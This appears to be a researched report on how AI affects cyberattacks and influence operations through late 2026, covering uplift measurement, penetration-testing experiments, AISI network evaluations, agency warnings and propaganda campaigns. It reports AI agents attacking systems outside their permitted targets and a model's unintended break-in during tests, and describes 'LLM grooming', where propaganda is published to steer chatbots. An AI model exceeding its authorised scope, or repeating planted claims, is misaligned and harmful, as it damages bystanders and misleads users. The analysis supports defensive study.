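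Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on more than 12,000 confirmed breaches, which the company collected from its own investigations, partner organisations and public disclosures. Its best-known figures on AI measure employees' use of AI and the content of malicious emails, rather than breaches. Verizon found that 15% of employees regularly used generative AI on work devices, and that 72% of those users had signed up with a personal or other non-corporate email address. Company data could easily end up somewhere the employer can't monitor, but most of those employees may never have uploaded anything confidential. Verizon also reported that AI-written text had become about twice as common in malicious emails over two years, but these emails are attempted attacks and don't necessarily lead to breaches.

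The same incident can therefore count in one set of figures and be missing from another. GTG-2002's thefts would belong in IBM's first group, and JADEPUFFER's attack in both the first and the second. The Australian spreadsheet would belong only in the third, provided the contractor's employer hadn't approved ChatGPT. If all of these had happened in Japan, the regulator's count of unauthorised access would include the thefts but not the spreadsheet, since nobody broke in. It would also include an intrusion by someone who guessed a password without using AI.

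## Has AI made cyberattacks more common or more damaging?

AI has made some attacks much faster and has probably made attempted attacks more common since about September 2026. It is still unclear whether AI has made attacks more damaging overall, because nobody has good figures on what the same attackers would have done without it.

### What a good measurement would need

Uplift is the difference AI makes to what attackers achieve. To measure it, investigators would need to count real attacks, know which ones involved AI, and work out what the attackers would have achieved without it.

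Cyberattacks are difficult to count. If an agent tries the same password at a thousand companies, that could be one attack or a thousand. Detecting whether attackers used AI depends on the traces they leave. Some agentic frameworks put their own names in the traffic they send, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then types the commands by hand leaves no sign of AI on the victim's network. Attributing an increase in attacks to AI is harder still, since attacks can also increase because of a war, a new criminal gang or a serious flaw in a popular program.

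*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) has a formula for one kind of uplift, in the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI)

Suppose 100 criminals would each attack 10 companies a year without AI, for a total of 1,000 attacks. With AI, they attack 30 each, and so do 50 people who couldn't have carried out attacks before, which brings the total to 4,500. The uplift is 4,500 ÷ 1,000, or 4.5, although each of the original criminals became only three times as active.

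In the paper's models, AI generally increased the number of attacks, although the most capable spies made fewer. These are modelled results rather than counts of real attacks. The formula also gives a failed login the same weight as an attack that closes a hospital, so it can't measure damage.

### An experiment with 40 people

Researchers can properly compare hacking with and without AI if they study volunteers instead of criminals. For *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly assigned one of each pair to work with AI. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in a copy of the same network. The AI users had Claude Code connected to a model from DeepSeek's Flash family, which is also popular with attackers who use ARTEX. The researchers then let the same AI agent attack the network alone.

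| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Highest score, weighted by severity | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Attacked something outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI found more weaknesses than the person without it. AI made an even bigger difference to how far people got. More than four times as many people with AI as without it reached the internal network, which outsiders can't connect to directly. But the best result came from someone working without AI.

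Working alone, the agent found more than the average AI user did, but everything it found was in the outer part of the network. The 20 AI users seem to have supplied what it lacked. They stepped in 1,131 times, about once every eight or nine minutes each, most often to tell the agent what to do next. That is far more supervision than Anthropic described in GTG-1002's campaign.

The experiment may exaggerate how much AI helps. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience and found that 95% had used language models for it in the past year. If the experiment's participants were similar to those surveyed, the ones without AI had lost a tool they normally relied on, and a criminal who had never used AI might do better than they did.

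Novices may gain less from AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes players with little expertise who followed their agents into "rabbit holes" on the harder challenges. Some kept regenerating answers, hoping one would work. Players who knew both security and AI scored higher because they could give the agent information it lacked.

### What officials reported in autumn 2026

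In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact" of cyberattacks over the next two years.

The increase was hard to see at first. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reports that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws.

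Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This may be consistent with its earlier statement, because victims often discover and report attacks weeks late. AI-assisted attacks can also rise without any change in the total if existing attackers switch to AI.

The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes it as saying that the agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Yet the NCSC also calls the frameworks "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible because an agent that uses only known techniques can still work faster than a person and search more thoroughly at little cost. Within minutes, it can find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.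 The agency says that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but organisations that don't follow it remain exposed.

On 5 December, the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). The FBI applies the term to ARTEX and similar frameworks, although "superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. The notice is otherwise consistent with the NCSC's account. The FBI says attackers have used these frameworks since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The frameworks stand out by how quickly they modify failed requests and use newly discovered passwords. To spot ARTEX, the FBI also suggests looking for the word "artex" in network traffic.

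The notice doesn't give the number of attacks, but it lists many internet addresses that attackers used. Other organisations can check their own records against the list, which they couldn't do with Anthropic's November 2025 announcement.

The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, that means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then, and attackers to use it to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC's assessment of the threat to 2028, draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't fully check these forecasts.

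### What has overtaken the February judgement?

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems couldn't yet carry out cyberattacks on their own. Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. In research, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple mistakes.

Part of this was out of date within months. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The unintended break-ins during that summer's security tests are better evidence of AI autonomy than most of the deliberate attacks, in which people usually chose the targets and often intervened. Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company's database with no human help.

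The report's other main judgement has held up better. The report described AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks as uncertain, because an apparent increase might come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. For example, ten major ransomware families had stolen 92.7% more data, but AI's contribution to the growth in data theft appeared limited. AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, where producing convincing text or video is most of the work.

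### The hardest practice network

The best evidence of what AI can now do alone comes from AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find weaknesses that its designers hadn't meant to leave.

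AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs in which it solved the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

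GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours in Constantin's headline and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the network, but building a network is a different job from breaking into it. AISI didn't report how long human attackers would have taken.

Both Astra models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its practice networks before. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer.

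According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error in the test gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started partway inside the network. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models can move through a network than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately.

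The network had automated security controls but no security team to notice the attack and respond. If an agent needs 15 hours, a good team has plenty of time to intervene, and the frameworks attackers use now tend to generate a lot of detectable activity. Zero Energy also lacked cloud systems and real users, which made it simpler to explore but left the models with no employees to trick and fewer ways to break in.

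AISI had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies to its public models. A criminal would have to get around those safeguards or find an equally capable model without them. The results therefore show what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer can make them do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than the test required.

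Models were less successful in another evaluation, in which Irregular, the company that built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, tested whether they could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Both did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty may be a poor guide to which challenges are hard for a model.

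The NCSC warned against taking the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could get into some British companies' networks. It expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, partly because AISI has found that they trail the best models by four to six months. That forecast could be too early, because AISI's findings cover progress only up to February 2026, and AISI cautions that they don't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps since then.

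### Do more known flaws mean more attacks?

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share of a larger total still means more exploited flaws. If the 1.4% applies to each year's new vulnerabilities, attackers exploited about 1,400 of those from 2026, compared with roughly 700 the year before. This wouldn't show that attacks had doubled, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against ten thousand. The number of exploited flaws from 2026 could also grow, since attackers have had little time to exploit those recorded in November.

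Exploitation can lag behind discovery for several reasons. Software makers and other defenders do much of the searching, and they want to fix what they find. Linux developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. A British government project that used AI to examine the government's own networks found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. Many flaws are also little use to attackers, because they are hard to exploit or affect programs that few people run. Attackers who can still get in with weak passwords and old flaws don't need thousands of new flaws.

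Finding a flaw is also easier than fixing it. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, TechInformed reports. A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. The NCSC says that state-linked hackers often exploit flaws that have had a patch for some time. The surge in discoveries could therefore make organisations that update quickly safer while putting slower ones at greater risk. The NCSC now advises patching internet-facing systems within hours.

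### Reasons to doubt the alarm

Many of the people who describe the threat also sell protection against it. Chris Anley, the chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that "AI-enabled attacks are the new normal", and his recommendations included investing in defensive AI. A security company has little reason to look for evidence against such a claim, though the claim may still be true. AI developers have mixed motives too, because warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is.

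The NCSC doesn't sell anything, although it is launching a £70 million centre to find vulnerabilities and has another £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. It has been fairly restrained about the attacks. It stresses that the weaknesses are old and that nearly all the attacks are preventable, which an agency trying to exaggerate the danger would be unlikely to do.

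A more serious problem is that investigators can count only the attacks they detect. ARTEX and similar frameworks are noisy, so an attacker who switches to one may be easier to catch than before. Recorded attacks could then increase even if successful break-ins didn't. Skilled attackers who use AI quietly would be missing from the figures, which would understate attacks that use AI. If future frameworks become stealthier, as the NCSC fears they might, detected attacks could fall while the problem gets worse.

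The labels are also imprecise. The NCSC described attacks that AI had assisted, but the headline of Martin's article called them "AI-driven". The FBI's term, "SI-enabled", is even vaguer. A total drawn from different sources may therefore combine polished phishing emails with largely automated break-ins.

Defenders use AI too, so total harm could stay the same even if AI helps attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that attackers would benefit more in the short term because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. An attacker may lose nothing if an agent crashes a server by mistake, but a hospital can't let a defensive agent shut down the wrong machine. In its annual review, however, the NCSC expected defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they control their own networks and can change them, though it said they would need investment and discipline to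 use it.

### Frequency, speed, skill and damage

Attempted attacks have probably become more frequent. The NCSC and the FBI both describe more activity, and the spying group Vapor Panda attacked many more organisations once it had ARTEX. Noisy tools might explain part of what the agencies are seeing, but not Vapor Panda's longer list of targets. The size of the increase is unknown. Successful break-ins may not have risen as much, because many automated attempts fail.

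The evidence on **speed** is the best of the four, because investigators can measure speed directly from an agent's records without knowing what else the attacker might have done. Speed matters most after the attacker gets in, when defenders may have minutes instead of days to respond. The FBI now recommends that organisations automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, then review afterwards.

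AI has also reduced the skill an attacker needs for ordinary targets, though having some still helps a great deal. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the agent couldn't reach the internal network without a person's help, while GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy on its own. The results aren't directly comparable because the networks were different, but they suggest that what attackers can do will depend less on their own training and more on which model they can get.

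There is little good evidence on whether AI has made cyberattacks more damaging. The NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly, but that figure doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and it predates the rise in September. If attempts have increased and a similar share succeed, total damage has probably increased too. The typical attack wouldn't necessarily do more harm, and many of the extra attempts may be against targets that a person wouldn't have bothered to attack.

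Attackers may do more harm to bystanders when they use AI. In the experiment, people with AI made 505 attempts against systems they had no permission to test, while people without it made 8. Four of the AI users made most of those attempts, but even without them, such attempts were much more common in the AI group. All the participants knew the limits and had a reason to respect them, while a criminal would have no such reason.

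## How is AI used in influence operations?

Propagandists mostly use AI to do their existing work faster. They use it to write and translate articles and comments, invent journalists as authors for the articles, and produce fake videos. People still usually choose the message and run the accounts. AI has helped propagandists much less with finding an audience.

### What an operation needs

An influence operation needs content, accounts or websites to publish it, an audience, and some way to conceal who is behind it.

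AI has changed the content of influence operations more than any other part. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a group that prompted ChatGPT mainly in Russian to write comments in Argentinian Spanish. The comments defended a Russian whom Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader.

AI can supply biographies, profile pictures and logos for an operation's **accounts**. A Chinese group also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Platforms can still delete the accounts. In another Chinese operation, they removed almost 200 within days, by the operator's own count.

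AI makes **concealment** easier in some ways and harder in others. Operators have told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they are Russian, and to avoid em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. (An article on a Ghanaian news site came out garbled because somebody had deleted the em dashes.) But a company that runs a chatbot can read what its users type. Some propagandists had ChatGPT polish progress reports for their bosses, which is how OpenAI learned about parts of their operations that didn't use its models.

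Reaching an audience is still the hard part of an influence operation. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI doesn't solve the problem of distribution, because propagandists still need a credible way to put their content in front of people. A Russian content farm later generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. This was only one batch, but the wording can hardly explain such a large difference.

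### Articles for fake news sites, and for real ones

The best evidence on mass-produced articles comes from DCWeekly.org, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators adopted a language model, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site's output doubled, and its articles stayed about as persuasive.

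Like CrowdStrike's evidence on Vapor Panda, this is a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI could explain part of the change. Doubling is also a fairly modest increase for a tool that can write an article in seconds. Perhaps someone still had to pick the stories, or the site had no use for ten times as many. Publishing twice as many articles also doesn't necessarily bring in more readers.

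Propagandists can also use AI to promote articles they have copied rather than generated. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian users who were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Its website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). One of the copies was a paper on migration that the site attributed to an Australian food scientist. The users mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the institute and its website.

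Fortune (2026) reports that the institute rejected the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank. But Fortune found an author who hadn't known the site was using her name, and found that some of the experts the institute listed had died before it was founded.

Another approach is to place articles in publications that already have readers. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), about a dozen real outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The social media comments that the same operators generated attracted little attention. This suggests that placing articles helped the operation more than its fake accounts did, although nobody knows how many of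 the outlet's Facebook followers read any of the articles.

### Personas that hold a conversation

A fake account is more convincing if it can reply to people. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, which the university has since released as *The GoLaxy Documents* (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security). In them, the company claims to have a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that can target individual internet users. Vanderbilt researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that the system mines social media to build psychological profiles, tailors content to each person's beliefs and weaknesses, and delivers it through AI personas that adapt as they go.

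DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new ‘gray zone conflict’ in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that the company GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy denies building a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and denies answering to any government body. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the Chinese government controls it directly.

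The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but weaker evidence of what its product could do, because companies exaggerate in internal presentations as well as in advertisements. A profile of a senator doesn't show that any persona spoke to that senator. The researchers link the company to operations during Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election, according to Lawfare, but the Hong Kong protests took place before convincing chatbots were widely available.

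OpenAI has documented fake personas holding conversations with people, though the clearest case is a fraud rather than an influence operation. A Cambodian romance scam ran adverts that led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot passed them on to other fake characters, which people and software operated together. OpenAI thinks the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month.

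A Chinese group posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks. They used ChatGPT to write messages urging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to talk about failures of US policy. The operators directed the effort themselves, trying to influence one person who already had an audience.

### Fake videos and the 2026 midterms

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared on X, falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate, in 2024. The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council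 on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports more than 1.3 million views for one post.

View counts are a poor measure of how many people saw a video. Another Russian network, Matryoshka, posted deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher telling people not to vote for Democrats. Bloomberg found that its clips could get 200,000 views in the first hour and then no more. Hardly anyone liked or reposted them, so most of the viewers were probably bots.

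To find an audience, a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload emails its own fakes to hundreds of news organisations and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. A debunking in a respected publication may reach far more people than the original post did. Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, though the operators may not have wanted that attention.

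Mark Warner and Jim Himes, two senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said that a classified report blamed Moscow for using AI to discredit candidates and the US midterm elections. Intelligence agencies had found no proven attempt to hack the voting system or the campaigns. People familiar with the intelligence said that China and Iran were also active, but that Russia was the most aggressive (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). Officials may also have missed some activity because cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

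Counts of false election claims don't measure how much AI was used to make them. By 26 October, the monitoring company NewsGuard had recorded 32 false claims about the midterms in 432 places across 12 platforms, but EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) notes that some may not have been AI-generated.

Americans themselves made a lot of AI propaganda, often openly. A campaign advert that discloses who paid for it isn't a covert influence operation, even if its images are fake. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton.

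Propagandists don't always want people to mistake AI for reality. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study separate from Wack and colleagues' paper with the same main title, covers Taiwan and India. Indian influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce their legal risks, and were trying to persuade people rather than deceive them.

Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the election, according to Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). He won, so the fakes didn't decide the race, but he could still have lost votes because of them. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust, which an election result can't measure.

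### Writing for chatbots

Propagandists can also publish text for AI systems to read. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the network's real target was chatbots. A chatbot might repeat the articles' claims as fact if developers train its model on them or if it finds them when it searches the web. The group called this "LLM grooming".

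A NewsGuard audit published in March 2025 seemed to confirm the theory. The audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. In October, a peer-reviewed study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

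| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | Four: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok |
| Questions | Based on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread | 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives, some of them NewsGuard's |
| Repeated false claims | 33% | 5% |
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 |

The choice of questions is probably the main reason the results differ. NewsGuard started with falsehoods it knew the network had published, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but doesn't reliably show how often ordinary users would encounter them. Its audits also normally include leading questions and requests from someone posing as a propagandist, and a chatbot is more likely to repeat a claim when the question assumes it is true. Some of the six or more chatbots that only NewsGuard tested may have performed worse than the four in the other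 study. Companies could also have fixed particular answers after NewsGuard's report publicized them.

The results for two of NewsGuard's own questions suggest this. One was whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and the other was whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump. Neither question produced any references to Pravda sites in the later study, according to its appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried both questions on ChatGPT and Copilot, which called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

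The studies also measured different things. A chatbot that repeats one of Pravda's claims may not have got it from Pravda, since the network copies nearly all its content from elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues therefore checked which sites the chatbots referred to. They attribute the references to Pravda to "data voids", subjects such as obscure rumours on which reputable sources have published little or nothing, so a search finds Pravda instead.

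Their analysis was small, and it is evidence about why chatbots cite these sites, not about what the network's operators want. Someone could still exploit a data void deliberately by inventing a rumour so obscure that no reputable source would bother to deny it. But if Alyukov and colleagues are right, publishing millions of articles on subjects that newspapers already cover well is mostly wasted effort.

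The Talarico video shows how a void can open without any such plan. The next morning, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused him of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim, and AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention it. The video was less than a day old, so the chatbots presumably got the claim from the live web and not from their training data. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, says it isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots or just benefited from them.

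Many more people now get political information from AI. In a survey of American voters, one in five planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Campaigners have noticed, and the left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. A conservative group has studied which sources chatbots cite. Both groups want some of the same influence that NewsGuard suspects the Pravda network of seeking, but they don't hide who they are.

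### Wrong answers that nobody planted

Chatbots can also mislead voters when no propagandist is involved. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

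These answers are malfunctions, like the hospital chatbot that gives the wrong dose. They could still do more damage than a deepfake, since someone who believes a false deadline may not vote. The same answer would be manipulation if somebody had planted the false date for the chatbot to find. The voter can't tell a malfunction from manipulation, and an investigator would have to trace where the answer came from.

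Chatbots did better with well-known conspiracy theories. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 on claims such as rigged voting machines. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back. This fits the data-void explanation, because many reliable sources have addressed those claims. But most of the chatbots couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves, so a voter who asks one whether a video is real may get a confident wrong answer.

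### What the companies have found

OpenAI publishes detailed reports on influence operations that use its models. It often rates their impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 is for content that stays within one community on one platform, category 3 is for operations that reach several communities on several platforms, and category 4 is for those that spread to mainstream media.

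| Operation (2026 report) | Likely origin | Main activity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (February) | Russian speakers, with a user in Pakistan | Defended an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Low category 4 |
| No Bell (February) | Russia | Placed articles by a fake academic on African news sites | Low category 4 |
| Fish Food (February) | Russia | Wrote comments for accounts on X and Telegram | High category 3 |
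| "Cyber special operations" (February) | China | Harassed dissidents and attacked Japan's prime minister | Almost no engagement with the posts OpenAI found about the prime minister |
| Data Center Bandwagon, and Tech and Tariffs (June) | China | Criticised American data centres and tariffs | Category 1 |
| Burke Institute (August) | Russia | Promoted a fake think tank | Low category 3 |
| Dark Clark (October) | Russia | Ran a fake research centre in Latin America | Drew fact-checks and official denials |
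| Bogus Bylines (October) | Iran | Placed articles by seven fake journalists | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

The last two names come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. In 2024, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first such report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The two operations in category 4 reached it by placing articles on regional news websites, which propagandists did long before AI, so their higher scores don't show that AI has made propaganda travel further since then. Trolling Stone's typical Facebook posts had fewer than ten likes, comments or shares. The scale measures where content travels, not how many people believe it.

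A chatbot's refusal can do little to stop an influence operation. As part of the Chinese "cyber special operations", a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort used Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers.

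The campaign against Takaichi still drew little attention. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. Yet the user's reports described a large staff, with 300 operators in one province alone and similar teams in others, although the user had a reason to exaggerate to superiors.

OpenAI isn't a neutral observer, particularly of a campaign against the data centres that AI companies need. Its June report could encourage readers to dismiss ordinary Americans' complaints about electricity prices as Chinese propaganda. To its credit, OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and says it found no evidence that the operation spread beyond its own accounts.

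Figures from other companies are hard to compare with these. Google said in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of Gemini use by the influence operators it had identified. In July 2025, Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content, over ten times its figure for 2023. Neither number measures reach, and both predate OpenAI's 2026 reports. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that AI companies should publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do, which would at least let researchers follow an operation across companies' models. Some operators already use AI from more than one company. The user behind No Bell also wrote prompts for Gemini, and the Russian operation in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) made videos with other companies' tools.

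Outside researchers at Graphika examined nine established influence operations, including Russian and Chinese ones, and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI but often produced poor-quality work with it, according to the NBC News story *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025).

### The warning about AI swarms

A swarm of AI-controlled personas would combine most of these methods and replace most of the people who carry them out. In the *Science* article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) warn of large numbers of personas that remember past conversations and work towards a shared goal. Each persona would write differently so that they didn't look like copies, and they could test messages and adopt whatever worked.

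The main danger they describe is a false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, so a few thousand convincing strangers who appear to agree might be more persuasive than one strong argument. A swarm could also harass critics, infiltrate online communities, or fill the web with text for future models to learn from.

Investigators have seen parts of this:

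| Feature of a swarm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities with memories | GoLaxy claims something close to this. Investigators have found many lasting personas, but less evidence of memory |
| Coordinated but varied messages | Common, though people usually do the coordinating |
| Adapting to responses in real time | GoLaxy claims this, with little public evidence that it works |
| Little human supervision | Mostly absent. The Chinese operation relied on hundreds of staff |
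| Activity on several platforms | Common |

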